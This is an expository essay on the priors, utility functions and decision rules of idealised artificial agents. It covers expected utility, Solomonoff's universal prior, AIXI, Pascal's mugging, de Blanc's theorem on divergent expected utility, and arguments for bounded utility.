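# Rationality constraints on the priors and utilities of artificial agents

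## What the designers of an agent must fix: prior, utility and decision rule

Decision theory studies how an agent, meaning anything that chooses, whether a person, a firm or a machine, ought to choose when it does not know what will follow from its actions. The standard answer is that it should maximise expected utility. Before it can do so, it needs a prior, which gives the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before it has any evidence; a utility function, which gives each outcome a number; and a decision rule, which turns probabilities and utilities into a choice. People already have beliefs and desires of some sort, but somebody has to supply an artificial agent with its prior, utility function and decision rule. The agent cannot work these out for itself, because it would need them to do so.

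Some of the designers' choices seem forced, because an agent without them would be incoherent whatever it believed or wanted. Designers make other choices only to keep the agent from doing something absurd. The two kinds are easy to confuse, and the confusion matters because two natural choices, a prior that rules nothing out and a utility function with no upper bound, cause problems when combined.

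### Expected utility

The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability that the action leads to each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered whether or not it rains, which has utility 5. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and stays dry and unencumbered if it doesn't (utility 10). Leaving the umbrella at home therefore has expected utility 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, while taking it has expected utility 5, so the walker should take it.

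If the three utilities change from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4. The designers must therefore specify the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as the ranking of outcomes. They can choose any zero point and unit, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes the decision.

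Why choose by this average and not, say, by the worst thing that could happen? The best-known argument comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 started from preferences among lotteries, that is, options that yield outcomes with known probabilities. They imposed four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
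- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the agent mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if, for some utility function, the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function is unique apart from its unit and zero point.

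Not everyone accepts the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a famous problem for Independence, from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery in which 66 of 100 tickets pay $2,400, 33 pay $2,500 and one pays nothing. If those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the chance of $2,500. Independence implies that their preference should stay the same, because both options changed in the same way. Yet the switch does not strike most people as foolish.

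In its usual form, the theorem covers only lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, notes that extending it to infinitely many outcomes requires a further condition, a version of dominance: replacing each lottery in a mixture with one at least as good must not make the mixture worse. An agent that considers infinitely many hypotheses needs the extended result.

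The theorem yields a utility function for any preferences that satisfy its axioms, and it does not restrict what the agent values. An agent can satisfy the axioms whether it cares only about feeding the poor or only about the number of bricks in Belgium. The theorem also does not help with choosing a prior, because the probabilities are already given in the lotteries. Leonard Savage proved a stronger theorem in 1954, which recovers both a utility function and a unique set of probabilities from an agent's preferences. This is useful for describing an agent that already has preferences, but less useful for building one, because the designer has no preferences to start from until the probabilities and utilities are in place.

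### Evidence and bits

An agent with a prior revises it by Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other. Yudkowsky (2016) gives the example of a medical test in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1:4. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, a likelihood ratio of 3:1. A positive result therefore gives odds of 3:4. This raises the probability of sickness from 1/5 to 3/7, or about 0.43, so the patient is still more likely to be healthy.

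Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the multiplication into addition, with evidence measured in bits. One bit of evidence doubles the odds. The medical test supplied about 1.6 bits, while 20 bits would multiply the odds by about a million. In Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a hypothesis starts at −30 bits, about a billion to one against, and receives 5 bits of support. This leaves it at −25 bits, still more than thirty million to one against.

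Strong evidence is nonetheless common. In *strong evidence is common*, Xu puts the prior odds that a stranger is named "Mark Xu" at a generous one to a million. Someone who hears him introduce himself would probably then bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence agrees, so a few spoken words have provided about 24 bits of evidence. An agent can therefore come to believe a hypothesis that began with a very low prior, unless that prior was exactly zero, in which case no evidence can raise it. The prior's effect never fully disappears, however. If two agents agree on every likelihood but start 30 bits apart, they remain 30 bits apart, even if enough evidence brings both of them close to certainty.

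### The universal prior and AIXI

A designer who wants an agent to be able to learn anything will look for a prior that gives everything learnable a probability above zero. Ray Solomonoff proposed one in 1964, with computer programs as the hypotheses. It rests on a measure of simplicity now known as Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A million zeros in a row have low complexity because a very short program prints them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. These lengths are relative to a reference machine, the universal computer or programming language chosen for writing the programs.

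To get from complexity to probability, imagine feeding the reference machine a program made of coin tosses. The universal prior of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x. As a given program of length |p| turns up with probability 2^(−|p|), this comes to

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Each additional bit of program length halves a program's contribution to the universal prior, so a program 20 bits longer than its rival starts about a million times less probable. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) connects this prior with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence and Occam's preference for the simplest. The prior reflects both because it gives every computable hypothesis a nonzero probability and gives simpler ones more.

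Solomonoff's method learns fast because its prior gives some weight to every computable source of data. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, cite an error bound that holds for any such source. If a predictor that already knew the source would make E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus an excess that grows no faster than the square root of E.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds a decision rule. The agent acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and acts again. It treats its surroundings as a weighted mixture of all the environments in a class that includes every computable one, with weights from the universal prior. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected total of discounted future reward across all possible futures. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI is optimal in that no other agent has a higher expected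 reward on average across environments, when they are weighted by the same universal prior that AIXI uses. It does not earn the most possible reward in every environment.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI "nearly parameter-free", but its designers still choose the reference machine and the rate at which future rewards are discounted. The reference machine determines the universal prior, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever converging on optimal behaviour. In Leike and Hutter's version, the designers also confine each reward to the range from 0 to 1, which limits how much the agent can value any outcome.

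When Wyeth and Hutter replace the reward signal with a general utility function over the agent's whole history, the designers must also decide how to interpret missing probability. Some hypotheses in the mixture predict the future only up to a point and leave the remaining probability unassigned. The designers can treat this missing probability as a chance that the agent dies, in which case they must specify the utility of a history that ends early, or they can treat it as ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

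A real computer can carry out only some of this. With a short list of hypotheses and outcomes, Bayes' rule and expected utility are simple arithmetic. For Kolmogorov complexity, a machine can keep finding shorter programs for the same string, but it has no general method for determining when it has found the shortest. The universal prior can be approximated from below by running more and more programs and adding up the weights of those that produce x. AIXI can't be approximated even in that sense, because Leike and Hutter prove that no procedure, however long it runs, is guaranteed to settle on AIXI's choices. Part of the reason is that two actions may have exactly equal value, and it is difficult to establish whether they do. If the designers define value suitably and accept an agent whose expected reward falls short of the best by some small fixed margin, a procedure exists that finds such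 an agent's choices in the limit, though nobody can say in advance how long it needs.

### Assumptions, constraints and patches

The reference machine, the discount rate and the cap on rewards are all built-in assumptions, meaning that the designers fix them and the agent does not derive them through its own reasoning. A feature can be a built-in assumption whether or not there is a good reason for it.

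A principled constraint is a condition on probabilities or utilities that a general requirement of rationality justifies, not merely the one verdict it was introduced to produce. A patch is a rule that designers add to an agent to remove one known failure. Designers may build either into the agent as an assumption, and the code might be identical. For example, a cap on utility is a principled constraint if coherent preferences require one, and a patch if the only reason for it is that the agent behaves better with it. The designers' motive does not determine which it is, because someone looking for a quick fix may find a rule that has a deeper justification.

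Three questions help to sort the cases. Does the rule follow from a requirement that applies to every case? Does it give acceptable verdicts on cases its designers did not have in mind? And would the agent endorse it on reflection, using its own probabilities and utilities to decide whether to keep it? Endorsement is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent with peculiar values will endorse peculiar rules. Rejection is stronger evidence, because it means the agent has a reason to get around the rule.

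Take the condition that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one. Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.6 and dry weather 0.6 as well. It regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not. Having bought both, it has spent $1.20 and will get back exactly $1. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose it money whatever happens. (The counterpart for preferences is a money pump, a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own lights.)

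The condition that an agent's probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to 1 applies to any statement, not just those about weather. It gives sensible answers about dice and diagnoses, though nobody considered those cases in framing it. Another axiom of probability, which demands certainty in every logical truth, is harder to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* raises the case of someone who has no idea whether a complicated statement is a logical truth, for whom a confidence of 0.5 seems more reasonable than 1. That case is no objection to the sum condition, which is met by giving 0.5 to both the statement and its negation. An agent that cares about money at all can also endorse the condition without new values, because it can see what is wrong with paying $1.20 for $1 and will want its probabilities repaired.

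By contrast, designers might hard-code a refusal to pay strangers after an agent hands its savings to a passer-by who promised it a fantastic return. No general requirement of rationality is specifically about strangers, and the rule also blocks worthwhile purchases. If the walker from the earlier example sets out without an umbrella and meets a street seller whose price amounts to 0.1 units of utility, buying is worth 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 and walking on is worth 4. The rule forbids the purchase, so the agent loses 0.9 units by its own reckoning and has a reason to send a friend to buy the umbrella if it can. The rule also fails to stop a swindler who asks for a favour instead of cash, because the designers never changed the probabilities and utilities that made the original offer attractive.

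The universal prior is harder to classify as either a requirement of rationality or a designer's choice. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) try to characterise Solomonoff's method by demands on an agent's behaviour. Their key concepts are rationality, computability, indifference and time consistency. Rationality and time consistency are plausible requirements on any agent. Computability looks more like an assumption about what the world contains, which an agent could reject without contradicting itself.

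## When expected utility has no value: Pascal's mugging and de Blanc's theorem

The universal prior penalises long programs, but the amount at stake if a hypothesis is true can grow much faster than the penalty, because a short program can describe an enormous world. This doesn't matter when the agent is only predicting what it will see, since no hypothesis can give a prediction a probability above 1, and the contributions of long programs therefore shrink towards zero. But those contributions can grow instead if the agent multiplies the probabilities by utilities that have no upper limit, for example because it counts each life saved as exactly as good as the last.

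### A stranger who names a large number

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and claims to have magic powers from outside the computer simulation we supposedly live in. The stranger threatens to use these powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless paid. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows give a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, with 7,625,597,484,987 layers, and four arrows repeat the three-arrow operation. Nobody could write the number out, but a very short program would compute it given enough time and memory. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the program's length and not on the time or memory it needs, so under a prior based on this complexity, the size of the number hardly lowers the probability of the threat.

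The name "Pascal's mugging" alludes to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal reward makes it prudent to believe in God. Because that reward is infinite, critics can answer that other possible gods offer infinite rewards for the opposite conduct, and that these rewards are equally large. Yudkowsky's payoff is finite, so the agent can multiply it by its probability.

*Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky 2013) later used smaller numbers, which make the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose the stranger offers to save a googol lives (10^100) for the five dollars. His story is more complicated than it sounds in English, because a full version has to include the laws of the outer universe and the state of mind that led him to make the offer. If the shortest program for all this is 332 bits long, its prior probability is 2^(−332), or about 10^(−100), and the expected number of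 lives saved is about one, which is still a bargain at five dollars. But if the story needs 30 more bits, the expected gain falls to about a billionth of a life. That is worth roughly a cent if a life is worth $10 million, so a complexity penalty can justify refusing the offer.

A probability of 10^(−100) can't offset a promise of a googolplex lives. A googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol, so multiplying it by 10^(−100) subtracts only 100 from an exponent that is 101 digits long. The story would need a complexity of about 3 × 10^100 bits to bring the expected gain down to one life, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Yet a googolplex takes hardly more bits to describe than a googol, because it needs just one more exponentiation. Even if the stranger's shabby clothes and shifty manner amount to 50 bits of evidence against him, they subtract only about another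 15 from the exponent.

A person would dismiss the mugger as ridiculous, but Yudkowsky worried about a machine that calculates complexities and probabilities as its designers specified and has no separate sense of the ridiculous to overrule the answer. He considered penalising hypotheses that require a lot of computing time or memory. This would solve the problem, but he called it a hack. An agent with that penalty would have reason to think that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since the backdrop takes less computation. By the tests in the previous section, the penalty looks like a patch, because it removes one bad verdict and produces another in an unanticipated case.

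*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) retells the story with much smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Pascal out of his wallet. Pascal sensibly turns down offers of money, because he thinks the mugger is less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100. The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and asks Pascal how likely it is that this is true and that he will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^(−16). The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days for it. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days minus the one he gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

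A complexity penalty can justify refusing this offer. Pascal's stated probability corresponds to about 53 bits, and at 60 bits the deal would no longer be worth taking. A full account of a magician from the Seventh Dimension presumably needs more than 60 bits, and Yudkowsky says he would be willing to assign a probability below one in 10^18. He adds that a payoff must involve at least two exponentiations, as a googolplex does, to outgrow a penalty that is exponential in complexity. Bostrom's Pascal gets into trouble for a different reason. He commits to a single probability for every possible promise before hearing the number, so the mugger can name a number large enough to make the deal worth taking.

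### Bad verdicts and missing verdicts

People who hear these stories are likely to object that the agent pays a man who is almost certainly lying. A rule against paying strangers would prevent that payment, but remote hypotheses could still determine everything else the agent does. Even without a mugger, the agent can consider the hypothesis that its most trivial action affects 3↑↑4 people, and this hypothesis will outweigh all the action's ordinary consequences in its expected utility calculation. The hypothesis that the action affects 3↑↑5 people is less probable but outweighs the first.

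As that sequence never ends, there may also be no expected utility for the agent to maximise. Yudkowsky regards this as the underlying problem and regrets that his 2007 post did not make it clear. A simple case shows how it arises. Suppose that for each whole number n, starting from 1, the agent gives probability 2^(−n) to a hypothesis on which its utility is 4^n. The probabilities add up to 1, as they should. Each hypothesis contributes 2^(−n) × 4^n = 2^n to the expected utility, which is therefore

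2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + …

This sum has no finite value. If the agent stops adding after ten hypotheses, the total is 2,046, of which 1,024 comes from the tenth, whose probability is less than one in a thousand. If it stops after twenty, the total is 2,097,150, and slightly more than half still comes from the last hypothesis, whose probability is about one in a million. Any real machine has to stop somewhere, so it will always get a finite total, but that total depends mostly on where it stopped.

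Treating the expected utility as infinite does not always let the agent compare actions. Suppose a second action always leaves the agent with five units less than the first. It is worse whatever happens, yet its expected utility is also infinite, so expected utility gives the agent no reason to prefer the first. If very bad outcomes grow as fast as very good ones, the expected utility may not even be infinite. For example, if outcome n has probability 2^−n and its utility is −4^n for odd n and 4^n for even n, the running total of probability times utility is −2, 2, −6, 10, −22 and so on. The swings keep getting wider, and the total approaches neither a finite number nor infinity.

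We need some standard other than expected utility to call paying the mugger a mistake, and so far that standard is mostly intuition. Bostrom's Pascal makes no error by his own standards. But when expected utilities don't exist, the theory fails by its own standards, because an agent that cannot rank its options violates Completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. A condition that guarantees that expected utilities exist is therefore easier to justify as a principled constraint than one that only stops the agent from paying muggers.

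If an agent's expected utility sums have no value, it has no expected utility for paying the mugger or for refusing, so it does not conclude that it should pay. An agent reaches that conclusion only when it leaves out all but a few of the hypotheses, as Pascal does when he considers only the mugger's promise.

### De Blanc's theorem

The series with 2^(−n) and 4^n diverges because of the numbers chosen for it, and milder payoffs would have converged. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proves that an agent with a prior like Solomonoff's has no such luck. His agent interacts with its environment as AIXI does, and an environment is a function that determines each perception from the actions so far. He makes three assumptions:

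- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment.
- Some program, given the description of a computable environment, returns a positive number no greater than the agent's probability for it. The program also has to return a number when the description turns out to be faulty. The prior itself need not be computable.
- The utility function depends only on the sequence of perceptions and is "computably unbounded" from above. This means that some program can look at the beginning of certain perception sequences and return a minimum that the utility will reach however the sequence continues, and that these minimums have no upper limit. For an agent that collects points nobody can take away, the score so far is such a minimum.

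The theorem is that the expected utility of every policy (a rule for choosing actions) is then either undefined or +∞. If the utility function is also computably unbounded from below, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

The proof constructs environments whose utility grows faster than their probability shrinks. De Blanc starts with a procedure that, given any target m, searches all possible beginnings of a perception sequence in parallel until it finds one that guarantees a utility of at least m. The search always succeeds because the guaranteed minimums have no upper limit.

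Next, he numbers all the computer programs that might print a whole number and stop, and turns each into an environment. Environment k first repeats everything the agent has perceived so far. It then runs program k, uses the search procedure to find perceptions worth at least the number the program prints, and shows them to the agent. (If program k never stops, environment k never produces anything more, so it isn't a genuine hypothesis.) By the second assumption, a program can calculate a lower bound on the probability of each environment. It can therefore also calculate a function r(j), the utility needed to make up for the lowest bound among the first j environments. If that bound is one in a million, r(j) is a million.

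Let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs prints. B is related to the "busy beaver" numbers, which measure how much a program of a given size can do before it stops. No computable function is greater than B for all sufficiently large j. Suppose some computable function f were. Then f + c would be greater than B everywhere for some constant c. A program can use its own number in the list, so for some m, program m prints f(m) + c. But B(m) is at least as large as the number program m prints, so f(m) + c can't be greater than B(m), which is a contradiction.

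Because r is computable, B(j) is at least r(j) for infinitely many values of j. For each such j, one of the first j programs prints B(j). That program's environment has utility at least B(j), and therefore at least r(j), which is at least 1 divided by the environment's probability. Its utility times its probability is therefore at least 1. The agent's expected utility contains infinitely many terms that are at least 1, so it cannot converge to a finite value.

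The agent perceives the same things in these environments whatever it does, so they appear in the sum for every policy. Experience does not rule them out, because each one reproduces the agent's whole history exactly and the evidence can only raise its probability. The agent is therefore in the same position however much it has learned about the world.

The earlier paper *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) contains the same idea in a simpler setting. The agent chooses one number, the environment returns another, and the agent's utility depends on the number returned. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. The 2009 version adds long sequences of actions and perceptions, and distinguishes utilities that are unbounded above from those that are also unbounded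 below.

*A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, proposes a counterexample to that "if and only if", using a list of possible worlds that the theorem doesn't allow. World i has probability 3/4^i and pays at most 2^i, whatever the agent does. Utility equals the payoff, which has no upper limit over the whole list, yet the expected utility is at most 3 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 3. The arithmetic is correct, but as several commenters replied, de Blanc's agent cannot choose its list of worlds. The list must include every computable function that agrees with the observations so far, and for any world on the post's list there are others that match it on everything observed and differ elsewhere. The poster eventually conceded the point.

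One commenter in that discussion thought the result was easy to oversell because it depends on being able to compute a lower bound on a hypothesis's probability without knowing whether the hypothesis makes sense. The proof does depend on this, but the objection is weaker against the theorem's use here because any prior that sets probabilities by program length makes such a bound easy to compute.

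### Do opposite possibilities cancel?

The most common reply to the mugger is that the opposite of his claim is just as likely. Perhaps he will kill the people only if he gets the money. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that typing QWERTYUIOP might cause vast suffering in some outer universe, and that nobody avoids typing it, because not typing it might cause it just as easily.

Yudkowsky's post already answered that unless the probabilities match exactly, the difference between them determines what the agent does. With a googolplex lives on each side, the two probabilities would have to agree to about 10^100 decimal places for the net effect to fall below one life. Another commenter argued that they wouldn't match because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Others doubted that this applies to someone who claims not to be human, or who has an obvious motive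 to lie.

Hiller and Hasan's *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023) gives a more careful version of the reply. In this continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal refuses to assign one probability to every promise. Instead, he sets the probability that the mugger delivers x days of bliss at 1/(10^6 × (x + 1,000)), which falls quickly enough to make any single promise worthless. The mugger then says that if he promises x days, 2^x colleagues will silently promise the same. This cancels the factor of 1/2^x that Pascal had given to the chance of the mugger promising x days, so the terms of Pascal's sum no longer shrink towards zero and the sum diverges. Pascal can restore convergence with a steeper formula, but the mugger objects that this is ad hoc, and Pascal admits that his only reason for it is to make the sum converge.

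A stranger then comes to Pascal's aid, arguing that for every far-fetched way in which paying might bring an enormous reward, there is an equally probable way in which refusing might bring the same reward. For example, one of the mugger's companions might reward Pascal for keeping his wallet. The mugger has mentioned only the possibilities that favor paying. Hiller and Hasan still want Pascal to take small probabilities into account when nothing offsets them. He should step back from the mugger, for instance, if that makes him less likely to be knocked out. They also accept that if the far-fetched possibilities do not balance, perhaps he should take the offer.

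The decision therefore depends on whether the possible rewards for paying and for refusing balance. Hiller and Hasan say that Pascal has no reason to expect more from one than from the other. That is plausible for a person with only vague opinions about the Seventh Dimension, but an agent with a universal prior assigns exact probabilities to both possibilities, based on program lengths. If the shortest program for "rewards those who pay" is one bit shorter than the shortest program for "rewards those who refuse", the first possibility is twice as probable, and with a googolplex at stake the agent pays.

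Hiller and Hasan also argue that the request itself is evidence against the mugger, because someone with unlimited powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet. If so, the balance may tip towards refusing. The agent would then keep its money, but remote hypotheses would still be making the decision, and a stranger with a better story could tip the balance back. Cancellation can at best prevent the bad payment. (If people invent such stories because they work, the agent also has to think about the incentives it creates, which is a matter of strategy as well as of probability.)

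When the sums have no value, cancelling the terms that two policies share does not always make the policies comparable. De Blanc's environments contribute equally to every policy, so they would cancel, but a small change to his construction prevents this. Each environment now shows the valuable perceptions only if the agent pays, and something dull otherwise. This adds little to the program, and the argument about B still works. The difference between paying and refusing then contains infinitely many terms of at least 1. Environments that show the valuable perceptions only if the agent refuses add infinitely many terms of −1 or less, so the sum of the differences does not converge in any order.

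Pairing the terms off does not give a definite answer either. The series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … totals 0 if each 1 is paired with the −1 after it, but 1 if the first 1 is set aside and each −1 is paired with the 1 after it. An agent that relies on pairing needs a reason to choose one pairing over another, and neither its prior nor its utility function provides one.

### Four ways out

De Blanc ends his 2009 paper with four assumptions that one could give up. The first is that utility depends only on perceptions. He regards this as perhaps the most questionable assumption in the paper, and compares it to caring about one's perception of one's family instead of about the family. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that cares about the world itself, but that agent's expected utilities may still fail to converge, and de Blanc suspects that the argument might extend to some utility functions of this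 kind. An unfinished draft, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)*, uses different assumptions and claims that under Solomonoff induction the expected utility of every decision fails to converge if the utility function is unbounded. Pascal's mugging is also a reason to expect little from dropping the assumption, since the threat has force only because the agent cares about victims in another universe whom it will never perceive.

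A second possibility is a utility function that no program can compute. De Blanc's example is an agent whose utility is the Kolmogorov complexity of everything it perceives. This utility has no upper limit, but its expected value is finite because a simple environment cannot produce very complex perceptions when the agent follows a computable policy. In his sample prior, environment number i has a weight of about 2^(−i), while the complexity of the agent's perceptions there grows only about as fast as the logarithm of i. However, an agent with an uncomputable utility function cannot work out exactly how well it is doing. This option also excludes most of what designers might want an agent to value without limit, such as lives saved or days of happiness, because a program can count them.

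The designers could also shrink the set of hypotheses, as the LessWrong poster did without meaning to. A commenter there explained that the agent could give zero probability to hypotheses whose only support is that nobody has ruled them out, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold at all times except on 21 October 2011. Few people would object to excluding that one, but the agent could never discover that it was wrong to exclude a hypothesis, which is what the universal prior was meant to avoid. The designers would also have to remove so many hypotheses that, among those left, payoffs no longer grow faster than probabilities shrink.

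A related way to avoid the theorem, not on de Blanc's list, is to keep every hypothesis but lower the probability of those with large payoffs. In the same LessWrong discussion, a commenter suggested dividing each hypothesis's probability by its utility. Another replied that this breaks de Blanc's second assumption. That assumption requires a lower bound on each hypothesis's probability that can always be computed, but the hypothesis's utility may depend on a computation that never finishes. Such a prior can therefore avoid the theorem, but the agent's probabilities then depend on what it values, unless there is an independent reason to think great influence is improbable.

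De Blanc's last option, and in his view perhaps the simplest, is to bound the utility function. If no outcome is worth more than some number b or less than −b, every expected utility lies between −b and b, whatever the prior. However, close enough to the upper bound, saving another googolplex lives makes almost no difference to the agent. An agent with a very high bound may also still pay the mugger.

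A bounded utility function doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists either. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment that gives the agent a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first takes a certain action. All the utilities lie between 0 and 1, so every policy has a finite expected utility. But waiting one more step always increases the reward, and an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no policy is best. To ensure that one exists, Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the far future make less and less difference to the total utility. In their setting, where the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, every continuous utility function is also bounded.

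## Bounded utility

Bounding utility may be the simplest of de Blanc's solutions, but it is a principled constraint only if something is wrong with unbounded preferences in general. Several arguments for this rely only on an agent's preferences among lotteries.

### A lottery that is better than itself

The shortest of these arguments is due to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He does not assume that the agent has a utility function, that it can compare every pair of lotteries, or even that its preferences are transitive. He derives a contradiction from three conditions:

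- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B while also preferring B to A.
- Unbounded utilities: there are a baseline outcome X0 and an endless sequence of outcomes X1, X2, X3 and so on, each more than twice as good as the one before. This means that the agent prefers an even chance of X0 or X2 to a certainty of X1, an even chance of X0 or X3 to a certainty of X2, and so on. It also prefers an even chance of X0 or X1 to a certainty of X0.
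- Dominance: if the agent prefers B1 to A1, B2 to A2 and so on without end, it prefers a mixture of the Bs to a mixture of the As in the same proportions.

An agent that counts every life equally meets the condition of unbounded utilities, since saving 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 … lives is a sequence of the kind the condition requires.

Now take a lottery L that gives X0 with probability 1/2, X1 with probability 1/4, X2 with probability 1/8, and so on. Replace each outcome with an even chance of the baseline or the next outcome in the sequence:

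| Probability | Outcome in L | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | X0 | even chance of X0 or X1 |
| 1/4 | X1 | even chance of X0 or X2 |
| 1/8 | X2 | even chance of X0 or X3 |
| 1/16 | X3 | even chance of X0 or X4 |
| … | … | … |

The agent prefers every replacement to the outcome it replaces, so by dominance it prefers the new lottery to L. But the new lottery gives X1 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, X2 with probability 1/8, X3 with probability 1/16, and so on. It gives X0 with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which is 1/2. These are the same probabilities as in L, so the new lottery is L. The agent therefore prefers L to itself, which violates antisymmetry.

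L is related to the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2^n dollars if the first heads comes on toss n. Each possible n adds 2^(−n) × 2^n = 1 dollar to the expected winnings, so they are infinite.

An agent could escape the proof by treating all such lotteries as equally good, but it would then see no benefit in an extra dollar whatever happens. Christiano's stronger results make this escape harder. One of them assumes only transitivity, the weaker form of dominance introduced earlier (replacements at least as good never make a mixture worse), and that a mixture of a worse and a better lottery lies strictly between the two. Suppose an agent holds a St Petersburg ticket and can swap it for a coin toss that gives it a fresh ticket on heads and nothing on tails. If it first looks at what its ticket pays, it will see a finite sum and want to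 swap, because it values even a half chance of a fresh ticket more than any finite sum. Since it would swap whatever it saw, it may as well swap without looking. A half chance of a ticket is then at least as good as a ticket, and by the same reasoning so is a one-in-a-million chance.

If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, even less is needed. Suppose a lottery pays 1, −3, 9, −27, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …, so that its outcomes contribute 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875, … to its expected value. If we pair up the outcomes from the start, each pair forms a lottery that is worse than getting nothing. If we instead set the first outcome aside and pair up the rest, the first outcome and every pair are better than getting nothing. An agent must therefore rank the whole lottery both above and below nothing if it accepts that mixing only bad lotteries gives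 a bad lottery and mixing only good ones gives a good one. Christiano thought that anyone who still wanted unbounded utilities should consider giving up probabilities as a way of describing uncertainty, though he later became more sympathetic to violations of dominance.

### Why dominance should cover infinite mixtures

Savage's theory of preference also implies that utility is bounded. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane explain in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables* that the first six of his seven postulates cover options with finitely many possible outcomes and allow unbounded utility. Adding the seventh, P7, which Savage needed for options with infinitely many outcomes, imposes the bound. Roughly, P7 requires that if an agent likes option f at least as much as every possible outcome of option g, it likes f at least as much as g.

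To see why this forces a bound, suppose utility is unbounded and let g be a St Petersburg game played for utility. The agent prefers g to each of its possible payoffs. Let g+ be the same game with the smallest payoff slightly increased. By Savage's other postulates, the agent strictly prefers g+ to g. But it still prefers g to every possible payoff of g+, so by P7 it likes g at least as much as g+, a contradiction.

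Both arguments therefore depend on extending a plausible principle from finite to infinite cases. Someone could accept dominance for finite mixtures but not for infinite ones, on the grounds that every decision an agent actually makes results from a finite computation. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) argues that the reasons for accepting the finite principle apply equally well to the infinite one.

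They imagine a woman called Lin, who values each extra dollar equally and holds a St Petersburg ticket. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate St Petersburg game and to add $100. The round trip costs $50, less than the $100 she would gain, so Lin sets off. On the stranger's porch she learns that his ticket pays $16. Her own is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she goes home without trading. She ends up with her original ticket and $50 less. She could have predicted this, because she would have turned back whatever the stranger's ticket paid.

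Lin can lose money even if she plans ahead. In another version, the stranger will visit Lin, tell her what her ticket pays, and then offer his ticket for hers plus $100. Lin knows that she will accept the trade whatever she learns. Before the visit, she regards that trade as worse than losing $50, so she pays $50 to prevent the visit, though she would do better to let him come and refuse the trade.

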